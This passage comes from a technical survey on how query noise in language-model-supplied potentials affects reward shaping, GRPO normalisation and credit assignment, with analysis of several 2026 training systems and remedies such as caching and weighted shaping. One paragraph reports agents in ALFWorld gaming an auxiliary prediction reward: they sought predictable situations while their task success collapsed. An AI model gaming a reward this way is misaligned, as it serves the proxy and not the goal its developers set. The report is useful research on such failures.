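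With labels from a real vision-language model, agents learned faster than with the sparse reward on all five tasks where the labels were better than chance. On button-press, where 59.4% of the labels were correct, they also learned faster than with a hand-designed reward. On the two tasks where the labels were at chance level, the improvement was slight. Each result is based on five runs.

Noisy advice had a good chance of helping in these tasks. Without shaping, some agents reached the goal by accident and then learned quickly, but many never reached it and received no reward in the entire run. As the earlier chain examples suggested, an unreliable potential can still be better than waiting to reach the goal by accident.

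On four tasks, agents did worst with five labels per round, but 10, 20 and 40 labels gave similar results. At 20 labels per round, a run of a million steps uses about 5,000 labels.

### Potentials that change between episodes

Keddouri and colleagues used a weighted sum of five progress measures as the potential and had a language model (Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters, temperature 0.1) revise the weights during training. In the most extreme condition, the program requested new weights before every episode. The potential then stayed fixed within each episode, so this condition is closest to caching the model's answer until the episode ends.

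The experiments tested QMIX, a method related to Q-learning in which several agents learn to cooperate from a shared replay buffer, on three tasks, with 100,000 episodes and five random seeds per condition. In Simple Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, they must collect food that one agent may be unable to lift. In SMAC 3m, three soldiers fight three opponents. Two further conditions limited changes to the weights. One gave each new set of weights only 20% influence on the current ones, and the other froze the weights for long phases.

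| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Smoothed weights | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 74.4% | 15.2% | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.1% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| SMAC 3m | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The figures are success rates, and they fit the idea that unstable shaping does more good than harm only if agents rarely succeed without it. In the foraging task, agents almost never succeeded without shaping, and all three versions solved the problem. In Simple Spread, agents already did well without shaping, and frequent changes ruined their performance with every seed. In SMAC 3m, agents had little room to improve, and frequent changes mainly made the results less consistent. But there is only one task of each kind, and the tasks also differ in reward density, episode length and the kind of cooperation required.

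Other results in the same paper make it doubtful that variation between queries caused the collapse in Simple Spread. Keddouri and colleagues took a trained policy with 80% success, chose a new instruction, fixed that instruction's weights and continued training for 5,000 episodes. Success fell to between 0% and 0.5% with each of the three instructions they tried. A single change of potential, with no query noise afterwards, was apparently enough to cause the collapse.

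A test of different amounts of smoothing on the weights also shows no steady effect of noise. When new weights had an influence of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, the final success rates were 42%, 86%, 57.5% and 85%, respectively. If variation in the weights were the main problem, success should fall steadily as the new weights' influence grows. But each result comes from a single seed, so the differences may be due to chance.

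The collapse may also depend on the learning algorithm. With a simpler method of combining the agents' action values, success in Simple Spread fell only from 80.0% to 75.2% when the weights changed every episode. That drop is less than half the standard deviation between seeds, which was about 11 points. The 15.2% result therefore shows that changing a potential during training can greatly reduce success, but we can't use it to estimate how much harm query noise does.

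### A potential without query noise that did not help

Removing query noise does not guarantee that shaping will help. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) uses a trading game in which theory gives the exact value of every state under the best strategy. A broker trades with two kinds of clients and chooses a trading speed at each of 5,000 steps. Using the exact values as the potential gives a shaped reward that is, on average, proportional to minus the squared distance between the chosen speed and the best one. The agent therefore receives feedback on its current action at every step, though this feedback fluctuates randomly.

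Those fluctuations raised the standard deviation of a single reward by about 75%, so its variance roughly tripled. They came from random market moves, not from a language model. Each move changes the value of the broker's position, and the potential passes that change on to the reward. Much of this variation cancels when rewards are added up over many steps, so the variance of the gradient need not have tripled.

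Wong and Campajola trained five pairs of PPO agents. The two agents in each pair had the same starting weights and market data, but only one was trained with shaping. Shaping improved the average payoff by 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14) and helped in three of the five pairs. In comparable runs, unshaped agents fell about 6 to 7 short of the best possible payoff, so the interval is wide enough that shaping could have closed the entire gap or nearly doubled it.

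The unshaped agents' critics could predict which states were promising, but when comparing two nearby actions in the same state, they picked the better one only 51.7% of the time. This kind of shaping should have addressed that problem. Shaping also changes the reward's scale, which may have made matters worse. The learner was sensitive to scale, since multiplying the original rewards by 100 in a separate test lowered the return for every seed. Adding query noise to an exact potential would only make it harder to benefit from.

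Using few seeds is a particular problem when scores are cached. Caching removes random variation within a run, but a different set of scores might have led to a very different result. Wang, Tang and colleagues measured this kind of variation in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), for reward functions that a language model wrote as code. They trained agents on a gridworld with a key and a locked door, using five functions and five seeds for each. Differences between the functions accounted for 96% of the variance in success, with an interval from 66% to 100%.

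These functions are not potential-based, so they can also change the best policy. In LavaGap, a gridworld with dangerous squares, agents trained with a function from a single request succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% without shaping. This difference can't be used to estimate the loss from a true potential. It is still a warning for experiments with cached scores, because repeating a run with new seeds but the same cache doesn't measure the variation between caches.

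### Can the noise help an agent explore?

In one experiment, random potentials led to better final results. After the maze, Devlin and Kudenko tested a game in which the first of two agents chooses between a safe option worth 5 and a risky one. After the risky choice, both agents gain 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they pick different ones. Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint strategy less than 10% of the time and otherwise usually chose the safe option. With random potentials, they learned the best strategy more often, whether the potentials were uninformative or favoured the losing outcome.

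The unshaped agents get stuck because the safe option has the higher average reward early on. While both agents still act at random, the risky option yields 10 half the time and −10 the other half, or 0 on average. The safe option always yields 5, so the first agent learns to prefer it before the two can coordinate. Random potentials between 0 and 50 can be larger than any of these rewards, so they can push the first agent back to the risky option, where the pair may discover how to cooperate. The noise helps here by breaking an early habit, and the maze had no comparable trap.

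The average level of a potential may also help. In the robot experiments of Müller and Kudenko, contradictory labels push the potential towards 0.45 in every state. With γ = 0.99, each move then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.0045, and an agent that never reaches the goal has a value of about −0.45 everywhere. A new critic's estimates start near zero, so actions the agent has not tried look better than those it has. This would encourage exploration as optimistic starting values do, and it might explain why even chance-level labels helped slightly. If so, the same constant potential would work without a language model.

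The most direct evidence that noise can help comes from training language models. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added random numbers with mean zero to the rewards for answers to mathematics problems. It used GRPO, which divides the differences in reward within a group of answers by their standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group, but the added noise makes the rewards differ.

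With this change, models took about 1,000 training steps to reach an accuracy that ordinary GRPO did not exceed after 9,000. Final accuracy rose from 89.07% to 90.76% on the GSM8K problems and from 48.01% to 52.55% on the harder MATH problems. The best noise level had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Noise with a fifth of that standard deviation had little effect, and noise with ten times that standard deviation could make performance worse.

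When the rewards in a group are equal apart from noise, GRPO divides the noise by its own standard deviation, which scales it up to the usual size of normalised rewards. The model then receives full-sized updates in random directions, however small the noise was. By contrast, in a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so noise of 0.03 barely changes the update.

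Wei, Yu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on a result that learning can be faster when rewards vary more. But that result concerns differences in reward between better and worse answers, and noise unrelated to the answers adds variance without making better answers easier to tell from worse ones. Their paper also proves that the expected gradient stays the same. Random exploration is therefore a more convincing explanation of the speed-up.

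Shaping with shared queries can have the same effect. The shaped return of an episode is the original return minus the score of the first state. If a program scores the same starting state separately for each episode in a group, the average score cancels when the episodes are compared, and only the query noise remains. Assuming a reward between 0 and 1, the noise measured on text models, 0.043 to 0.067, is about 1.5 to 2.3 times the best level in these experiments. A moderate amount of query noise could therefore help such an algorithm when most of its groups contain only failures.

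The benefit probably doesn't extend to every noisy potential. When Wei, Yu and colleagues replaced the discrete rewards with continuous scores between 0 and 1, adding noise had no visible effect on speed or final accuracy. Noise can help when rewards are identical by making them differ, but it adds little when they already do. A designer who wants random exploration can also add it directly and adjust its size, which is easier than relying on a language model's errors.

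### Noise level, discount factor and horizon together

None of these experiments varies the query noise, the discount factor and the horizon together. The table lists what each one changed and what it held fixed.

| Experiment | What varied | Scores used | γ | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and Kudenko, maze | Uninformative or misleading average | Shared | 1 | 41 to 1,000 |
| Goyal and colleagues | σ from 0.01 to 1.0 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
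| Lin and colleagues, artificial rankings | Accuracy and number of queries | Fixed network | 0.99 | Not stated |
| Müller and Kudenko, door-open | Accuracy | Network, retrained regularly | 0.99 | 500 |
| Keddouri and colleagues | How quickly weights change | Fixed within an episode | 0.99 | About 25 to 50 |
| Wong and Campajola | Shaping on or off | Exact values | 1 | 5,000 |

Only Goyal and colleagues added several known amounts of noise to the scores themselves. None of the experiments compares shared queries with separate ones, although the formulas predict the largest differences between the two.

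## What changes when the learner is itself a language model?

When a language model learns by reinforcement, the state is the text so far: the task, the model's own words and the output of any tools it has used. An action can be a single token or a whole turn, such as one command. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) let their agents make up to 64 tool calls per attempt, and an untrained model with 27 billion parameters solved only about 3% of their tasks. In this kind of training, rewards usually arrive at the end and are not discounted (γ = 1).

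Many training programs use GRPO, the method mentioned earlier that has no critic and compares G attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns a total reward of Rᵢ, its advantage is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Every token in the attempt gets this same weight, so the update makes the whole attempt more likely if it was above average and less likely if it was below. The group mean serves as the baseline for the starting state and needs no training, but it doesn't distinguish good turns from bad ones within an attempt.

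### One reward per attempt

Suppose the program adds all of an attempt's shaping rewards to its task reward and gives GRPO the total. With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, the total telescopes to Rᵢ − Φ(s₀). All attempts in a group start from the same state s₀, so if the program has cached that state's score, every total and the group mean drop by the same amount. The advantages therefore don't change, even if the potential is perfect.

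If the program requests a fresh score of s₀ for each attempt, only the query noise remains. The noise-free gain in the break-even formula is then g = 1, so the break-even noise σ* is zero. Separate queries on arrival and departure are worse because their noise grows with the number of turns. Over 50 turns, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.43 to 0.67 for the two noise levels measured on text, compared with 0.3 for a 0/1 reward with a 10% success rate.

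A mismatch in discounting can make shaping have an effect after all, though not a useful one. If the shaping rewards use γ = 0.99 but the program adds them up without discounting, the sum is

−Φ(s₀) − 0.01[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_T₋₁)].

If potentials average 0.5, a 50-turn attempt loses 0.245 in addition to Φ(s₀), and a 20-turn attempt loses 0.095. When all attempts fail, this difference is the only training signal, so the model learns to fail in fewer turns.

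### Dividing by the group's spread

Let s be the standard deviation of the task rewards in a group and ν that of the noise in an attempt's total. If the two are independent, GRPO divides by about √(s² + ν²) instead of s. The part of the advantage that reflects the outcome therefore shrinks by the factor

s/√(s² + ν²).

The table gives this factor for groups of eight attempts with 50 turns each.

| Successes | s | Shared queries, σ = 0.067 | Separate queries, σ = 0.043 | Separate queries, σ = 0.067 |
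|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the amount of noise makes no difference. Without shaping, a group of failures produces no update, but with noisy shaping, GRPO rescales the random differences to a standard size. Say four failed attempts get starting scores of 0.50, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.50. Their totals are minus these scores, and their advantages are 0, −1.41, 1.41 and 0. Training reinforces the third failure almost as strongly as it would a lone success in a group of four, which would get 1.73. Scores ten times closer together would give the same advantages. The effect would shrink only if the noise were smaller than the tiny constant that programs add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

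In hard tasks, every attempt in a group often fails. Hu and colleagues calculate that a model that succeeds with probability p fails G times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, which for groups of eight is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. Without noise, only the remaining 34% or 8% of groups contribute to the update, but even slight noise makes every group contribute advantages with a variance of 1. If the size of the policy's gradient terms is unrelated to the outcome, this multiplies the variance of the update by about 3 at p = 0.05 and 13 at p = 0.01. The number of attempts needed for the same precision grows by at least the same factor, not counting any benefit from random updates that encourage exploration, as in the reward-dithering experiments. Noise has the same effect late in training, when every attempt in a group succeeds.

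Some programs, including the one used for TEV, discard groups whose rewards are all identical and sample replacements. Query noise makes this filter ineffective because noisy rewards are almost never identical.

Small noise does little harm if the division is left out. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) analyses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the update is then only as large as the noise. With shared queries and σ = 0.067, the noise adds about 9% to the variance at p = 0.05, instead of tripling it.

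*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that this normalisation can fail badly with a reward that isn't random. Agents received an extra reward, in difference form, for predicting what they would observe next. All eleven runs that kept this reward and the ordinary normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agents learned to seek out predictable situations, so their predictions became almost perfectly accurate while their success rate fell towards zero. The prediction rewards must have differed between attempts at the same task, because a reward that cancelled to a constant within each group couldn't have caused this.

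The paper concludes that the danger depends mainly on how a reward's variance within groups changes during training, and also on how easily the agent can exploit the reward. In ALFWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop, no version of the extra reward measurably beat a baseline with the same normalisation. Even accurate signals did no better than content-free placebos.

### Credit for each turn

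Shaping can do more if each turn gets its own weight, for example one based on the rewards that follow it. With a terminal potential of zero, turn t then gets Rᵢ − Φ(sₜ), minus the group's average for that turn. GRPO has no baseline for later states, and the potential acts as one.

In the earlier 50-step example with a 10% success rate, a potential equal to the true probability of success roughly halves the variance, so g is about 2. If the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the break-even noise is 0.21 when it reuses each score and 0.03 when it queries twice. The measured noise is 0.043 to 0.067, so reusing each score leaves a wide margin, but querying twice makes learning slower than no shaping.

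As in the earlier example with full returns, though, the model can't learn anything from a baseline about a task it never solves. To learn from failures, it needs either credit for each turn's change in potential or a final score that stays in the reward.

Crediting each turn with only the immediate change in potential guides the model but, like any short horizon, makes learning depend on the potential being right. It also exposes the model to the noise in individual shaping rewards. With 50 turns and the measured query noise, the standard deviation of that noise is three to five times the average gain per turn.

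### Progress scores in four recent systems

Four papers from 2026 use or propose progress scores for training language models. TEV trains agents on long computing tasks. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train web agents with a method called MiRA. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, reward individual steps of mathematical proofs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, propose a potential based on how much of an answer remains.

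| Source | Added reward | Where the score comes from | Result without and with the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.25 × change in progress | A program, deterministic | Mean score 0.25 and 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues | α × change in predicted progress | A network, updated during training | Success about 35% and 43% |
| Kim and Yun | 1 per step if the proof passes, otherwise −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from there on | A proof checker, deterministic apart from a time limit | Problems solved 57.9% and 59.2% |
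| Zhang and colleagues | Change in predicted closeness to the end | A frozen network, deterministic | Not tested |

None of these systems uses a language model to sample a fresh score for every state, so their results show what progress scores can achieve with little or no query noise.

**TEV.** The training tasks come from programs that first construct a correct solution and then damage the files the agent receives. A second program can therefore check the agent's workspace after each turn. It awards weighted points for completed stages, and a stage never scores higher than the stages it depends on. The potential Φ is the total, between 0 and 1. An attempt earns

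1 for passing + 0.25Φ(s_T),

where s_T is the final workspace. Hu and colleagues keep the terminal potential on purpose. They tested 24 groups of eight attempts at a data-processing task, and all 192 attempts failed to earn the task reward. Every group would have had zero advantages without the final score, but with it the rewards differed within each group.

Keeping the score changes the objective, so a policy that passes less often can earn a higher average reward. Any passing attempt earns 1.25 and any failing one at most 0.25. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures end with Φ = 0.9, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures end with Φ = 0.1. The first earns 0.33 on average and the second 0.27. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

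The evidence for the shaping itself comes from a 9-billion-parameter model. On 18 test tasks, training with the task reward alone left the mean score at 0.25, the same as before training. Adding the progress reward raised it to 0.28 with one normalisation for the whole attempt and to 0.29 with separate baselines for each turn. The share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts rose from 0.06 to 0.11, a gain of one task. Shaping also cut the computing time per training step from 16.7 to 9.0 GPU-hours, probably because the program discarded fewer groups.

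Another version rewarded the level of Φ after each turn instead of the change in Φ. It matched the mean score of 0.29 but solved no additional tasks, and more of its attempts ran out of space before submitting an answer.

After training, the larger model (27 billion parameters) solved 28% of the tasks within five attempts, up from 17% and level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. This before-and-after comparison combines the effects of the new tasks and the progress reward.

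If a language model supplied TEV's potential, the final score could still be usable despite the measured noise. In a group of failures, the factor of 0.25 cancels in the normalisation, so the signal depends on how much the final potentials differ. If their standard deviation is 0.2, scoring each final workspace once with noise of σ = 0.067 shrinks the signal by only 5%. Adding up 50 changes computed from separate queries would shrink it by 58% at σ = 0.043 and by 71% at σ = 0.067. Both calculations give the same total on average, so a program that needs only the total should score only the final state, once.

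In MiRA, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of subgoals for each web task and checks which ones an attempt has completed. MiRA turns the results into progress labels that rise evenly between subgoals, and trains a network P to predict them. The shaping reward is α[P(s') − P(s)]. Random errors in the labels partly average out as P learns, like the random ranking errors discussed earlier.

MiRA keeps a critic, but trains it only on whether attempts succeed. Unlike an ordinary critic, it never learns the potential, so both the guidance and the influence of any errors in P last. The formula also omits γ and doesn't set the potential to zero at the end. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't meet the conditions of the classical theorem.

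On 165 tasks on websites such as GitLab and Reddit, the full method reached a success rate of 43.0%. Without the progress network, the success rate rose from about 31% and levelled off at about 35%. The subgoals were far from a perfect test of success, since 21% of the attempts that completed all of them failed, and 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one. They worked better as a graded score, which ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 84% of the time.

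Even with shaped rewards, short-horizon estimates could hurt early training. When Wang and colleagues based the advantages only on one-step errors, success dropped to about 25% early in training because the critic was still inaccurate, then later recovered to over 37%. Their full method avoids the drop by mixing in full returns.

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written as a series of commands, called tactics. Kim and Yun apply GRPO to the result of the whole proof, using groups of four attempts, then add a separate advantage to the first token of each tactic. This advantage is the tactic's score minus the group's average success. It isn't divided by a standard deviation, so when all four attempts fail, it pushes the model only slightly away from the tactics before the first error, and more strongly away from the tactic with the error and all later ones.

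The checker times out after 15 seconds and counts the proof as a failure. A proof that takes about that long to check might therefore pass on one run and fail on another, which would be a form of query noise, but the scores are otherwise repeatable.

The gains were modest. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the model solved 56.7% within 64 tries before this training, 57.9% after training on results alone and 59.2% after training with tactic scores. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, all three versions solved about 19%. Crediting each tactic with the scores of later tactics as well as its own lowered the MiniF2F result to 57.5%. This version was unstable, which Kim and Yun attribute to the lack of a critic.

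In an appendix, Kim and Yun interpret the tactic scores as differences in a potential, which they construct backwards from each finished proof. But this construction works for any sequence of rewards. The same partial proof may get different potentials depending on how the attempt continues, so the 1999 theorem doesn't apply, and Kim and Yun don't claim that it does.

Zhang and colleagues train a network to predict a "length value", a discounted measure of how many tokens remain in an answer. The output is near −1 when many tokens remain and near 0 close to the end. They propose using it as a potential, frozen during training and set to zero at the final token, so that it satisfies the classical conditions. The shaping rewards for an answer then add up to minus the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt, so they would have no effect under GRPO with one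 reward per answer. If each token received its own credit, the length value could serve as a baseline, but closeness to the end is a poor guide to whether the answer will be correct.

### Variance between answers and variance between queries

Noise in the task reward does more damage than zero-mean noise in a potential. El Mansouri and colleagues study 0/1 rewards that a faulty checker sometimes flips. If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The flips usually also raise the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With a success rate of 10% and both error rates at 10%, the difference falls to 0.8 and the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Together, these changes reduce the outcome's part of the advantage to 62% of its noiseless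 size. Zero-mean noise that raised the standard deviation to 0.38 would reduce it only to 78%.

El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that training with flipped rewards settles at a lower success rate. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a weaker reward signal counts for less against that penalty. In their idealised analysis, training without noise settles where

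p = 1/[1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) exp(−1/(β√(p(1 − p))))],

where p₀ is the original model's success rate and β the strength of the penalty.

The same argument applies to query noise, even though it is unbiased, because the noise adds ν² to p(1 − p) under the square root. For p₀ = 0.1 and a strong penalty of β = 1, training that starts from the original model settles at a success rate of 45% without noise. Separate queries over 50 turns with σ = 0.067 lower this to 28%, while shared queries hardly change it. Normalised GRPO with such a strong penalty is therefore an exception to the rule that unbiased shaping noise only slows learning. With β = 0.04, the value Kim and Yun use, the formula gives a success rate close to 100% with or without the noise.

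Estimating the flip rates and correcting for them improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming over the same reward models uncorrected. Query noise in a potential averages to zero, so there is no bias to correct, and rescaling the reward would increase the noise along with the signal.

More variance in the rewards can nevertheless speed up learning if it reflects differences between answers. Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that even an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher if it gives similar rewards to the answers a model is likely to produce. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a formula that explains why. The probability of an answer y depends on a number called its logit. In the simplest case, where raising one answer's logit doesn't affect the others, it grows at the rate

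π(y)[r(y) − average reward].

If all likely answers have nearly the same reward, the brackets are close to zero and the model barely changes.

Query noise increases the measured variance without increasing the differences between answers' average rewards. Suppose one scorer always gives answer A 0.8 and answer B 0.2, while another gives each answer 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. If the model produces both answers equally often, the rewards have a variance of 0.09 under either scorer. But only the first scorer's rewards train the model to prefer A, because the second gives both answers the same reward on average. Dividing by the standard deviation can compensate for small differences between answers, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor.

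Errors that repeat on every query change the average update, and Shang and colleagues show that some of these errors help. Suppose a model gives a fully correct answer 1% of the time, a partly correct one 30% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.16. The logit of the correct answer grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, and that of the partly correct answer at 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, about 12 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that partly correct answers like this one can stall learning for an arbitrarily long time. A scorer that mistakenly gave the partly correct answer 0 would prevent this. Errors about very unlikely answers have little effect, and so do most errors that leave an answer's reward below the average.

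This result is a warning for systems that keep a final progress score. With TEV's weights, a correct answer earns 1.25 and a failure with Φ = 0.8 earns 0.2. At the same starting probabilities, the failure's logit still grows about three times as fast. But Shang and colleagues assume exact gradients, which include the correct answer however rare it is. GRPO learns only from the attempts it samples, and an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. In the other 92%, partial credit can't keep the model from learning a correct answer it hasn't sampled, and it may be the only reward that differs between the attempts.

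## How can the cost of the noise be lowered or detected?

The remedies that add the least computation change only how a program stores and combines scores it already has. Others accept some bias or need more queries. Unless a source is named, the formulas below are derived here from the same noise model as before.

### Reusing and caching scores

A program that stores a state's score on arrival and subtracts the same number on departure halves its queries, with no drawback. At γ = 0.99, this lowers the noise multiplier c from 99.5 to 1 for full returns in long episodes, and from 17.1 to 1.02 for GAE with λ = 0.95.

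Caching lowers c further, to zero once the critic has learned the fixed errors. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the equivalence between shaping and starting values in Q-learning also holds for other temporal-difference methods. A cached error therefore acts as a wrong starting value in those methods too. However, the same wrong scores misdirect the agent in the same places until it has task rewards to learn from.

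### Taking the departure score out of the advantage

With shared queries, almost all remaining noise in a GAE estimate comes from the departure score Φ(sₜ). Its error enters the estimate in full, while a factor of 1 − λ shrinks the errors in later scores. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the departure score contributes 1 to the multiplier of 1.02, and all later scores together contribute 0.02.

The departure score acts only as a baseline, so a learned estimate that depends only on the state can replace it without changing the expected gradient. The multiplier then falls to 0.02. In the earlier 50-step example with an exact critic and σ = 0.1, shared queries added 68% to the variance of the GAE estimate. With a learned baseline, they would add less than 2%.

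The heuristic-guided method of Cheng and colleagues has the same effect. It adds (1 − λ)γΦ(s') to each reward and never subtracts Φ(s), so an ordinary critic supplies the baseline. The noise variance in a single reward drops from 1.98σ² to 0.0025σ², which also makes the critic's targets less noisy. Cheng and colleagues also prove that if the heuristic stays within the original task's value bounds, the altered task's values do too. This avoids the change of scale that they blame for the poor results of ordinary shaping.

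This remedy requires training a baseline, whereas the potential is available from the first episode. It is also useless at λ = 1, because the factor 1 − λ is then zero and the shaping disappears along with its noise.

### Scaling the shaping down

Multiplying every potential by a weight β gives another valid potential. This multiplies the noise variance by β², so a β between 0 and 1 reduces the noise, but it also weakens the useful part of the shaping. For full returns, the best β can be found by treating the potential as a control variate, a term with a known average that cancels some of the variation in an estimate. Keane and Gao also describe baselines as control variates.

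One step contributes ψ(G − βΦ − βn) to the gradient, where n is the query noise in the return, with variance cσ². The terms ψΦ and ψn average to zero, so β affects only the variance. Divided by the average of ψ², that variance is

v₀ − 2βC + β²(W + cσ²).

Here C is the covariance of the noiseless shaping term ψΦ with the term it offsets, ψG, and W is the variance of ψΦ, both divided by the average of ψ². The noise adds nothing to C because it is independent of the return. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

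β* = C/(W + cσ²),

and the variance at that weight is

v₀ − C²/(W + cσ²).

The subtracted term cannot be negative, so the best weight, β*, never raises the variance above its level without shaping. As the noise grows, β* goes to zero. Weights between zero and 2β* lower the variance and larger weights raise it, so full-strength shaping, which has a weight of one, raises the variance when β* is below one half.

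In the earlier two-action example, a noiseless potential of 0.9 quadrupled the variance. C is 0.27 and W is 0.81 in that example, so β* is one third, and multiplying the potential by β* gives the ideal baseline of 0.3.

The example is a noisy case with v₀ = 0.09 and C = W = 0.06, which corresponds to a noise-free gain of 3. The last two columns give the number of episodes needed relative to no shaping, for γ = 0.99 and long episodes.

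| Queries | σ | β* | Episodes at β = 1 | Episodes at β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.043 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shared | 0.067 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Separate | 0.043 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.84 |
| Separate | 0.067 | 0.12 | 5.3 | 0.92 |

When each score comes from a separate query, the best shaping weight prevents the slowdown but recovers little of the gain from shaping. Reusing scores helps far more, so it should come first.

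A program can estimate β* without knowing σ by regressing the task returns on the negative of the summed shaping rewards, with no intercept and with each step weighted by ψ². Noise in the scores increases the variance of the summed rewards but not their covariance with the returns, so the fitted slope is already C/(W + cσ²). The data should come from earlier batches, because a weight fitted to the current batch depends on that batch's actions and can bias the gradient.

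The formula fails for an agent that has never succeeded. The agent's returns are all zero, so C and β* are zero as well. Minimising variance would then switch off the shaping in the tasks where the agent most needs guidance, so the formula makes sense only once successes are reasonably common.

### Decaying and learned weights

As a critic learns to predict the returns, it leaves less for the potential to offset, so C and the best weight shrink. This is an argument for reducing β during training, preferably between episodes. If the program multiplies finished shaping rewards by a weight that falls within an episode, their discounted sum becomes

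−β₀Φ(s₀) + Σₜ≥₁ γᵗ(βₜ₋₁ − βₜ)Φ(sₜ).

The second part is a bonus for spending time in high-potential states, and it can change which policy is best. Multiplying each potential by the weight for its time step, as in γβₜ₊₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − βₜΦ(sₜ), removes the bonus.

Gupta and colleagues learn the weights instead. Their method, BARFI, trains a policy in an inner loop on a weighted mix of task reward and auxiliary reward, and adjusts the weights in an outer loop to raise the policy's return on the task reward alone. They tested it on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps. With an auxiliary reward that favoured a poor policy, adding the two rewards gave a score of 9, while BARFI reached 476. With a helpful auxiliary reward, BARFI scored 487, slightly below the 499 from adding the rewards.

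These tests concern misleading rewards, not noisy ones. The learned weights also vary from state to state, so a shaping reward weighted by them would no longer telescope. The outer loop has little to learn from until the agent earns some task reward.

### Lowering λ or γ

Lowering λ reduces the noise only when the queries are separate. It also makes the estimate depend more on the critic, which introduces a bias that shrinks as the critic improves.

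Lowering γ also reduces the noise from separate queries, but it changes the task, and more data can't correct that. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 after 20 steps or 0.3 after 5. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values are 0.82 and 0.29, so the larger reward is the better choice. At γ = 0.9, they are 0.12 and 0.18, so the smaller reward is better.

### Averaging several queries

The average of k independent scores has variance σ²/k. Whether this is a good use of money depends on what else it could buy. Suppose each environment step costs e, including the computing for the agent, and each query costs q. A fixed budget pays for a number of steps proportional to 1/(e + kq), so the variance of the final estimate is proportional to

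(v + cσ²/k)(e + kq),

where v is the variance of the shaped estimate without noise. Going from k to k + 1 queries lowers this product if

k(k + 1) < (cσ²/v)(e/q).

In the example with v = 0.03 and shared queries at σ = 0.067, cσ²/v is about 0.15, so a second query is worth more than additional steps only if a step costs over 13 times as much as a query. Steps might cost that much on a real robot, but they rarely do in a fast simulator. At a success rate of 1% with the same gain of 3, v is about 0.0033, and a step only has to cost more than about 1.5 times as much as a query.

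Reusing scores lowers the noise with far fewer queries than averaging does. To match the noise level of a single reused score, a program that makes separate queries would need to average about 100 queries per score with full returns, or 17 with GAE.

It works better in combination with a cache, because the program pays for each average only once. On the earlier reversible chain, the scores of a state's two neighbours differ by 2/H on average. For this gap to be z standard errors wide, each state needs

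k = z²σ²H²/2

queries. With 50 moves, z = 2 and σ = 0.067, that is 23 queries per state, or 1,150 in total. An agent that learns the directions from fresh scores needs about 4,500 tries of its actions, each with at least one query. If the program cannot score all the states in advance, it can query again on each of the first k visits and store the running average. The best policy stays the same as long as each visit uses the same stored number on arrival and on departure.

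Repeating one prompt k times averages out only the query noise. Spreading the same k queries over equivalent prompts also reduces error that depends on the wording. Neither method removes errors that the model makes under every prompt.

Sometimes a program can compute the average instead of sampling it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials that depend on which stage of a task the agent has reached, as judged by unreliable sensors. In one example, the agent has to fetch coffee. The sensor for the coffee machine is right 99% of the time, but coffee machines are so rare on the map that a detection has only a 65% chance of being genuine. The method therefore weights each stage's potential by the probability that the agent has reached that stage. If the two stages had potentials of 0 and 1, the weighted potential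 would be 0.65, whereas drawing a stage at random from the same probabilities would add a variance of 0.23.

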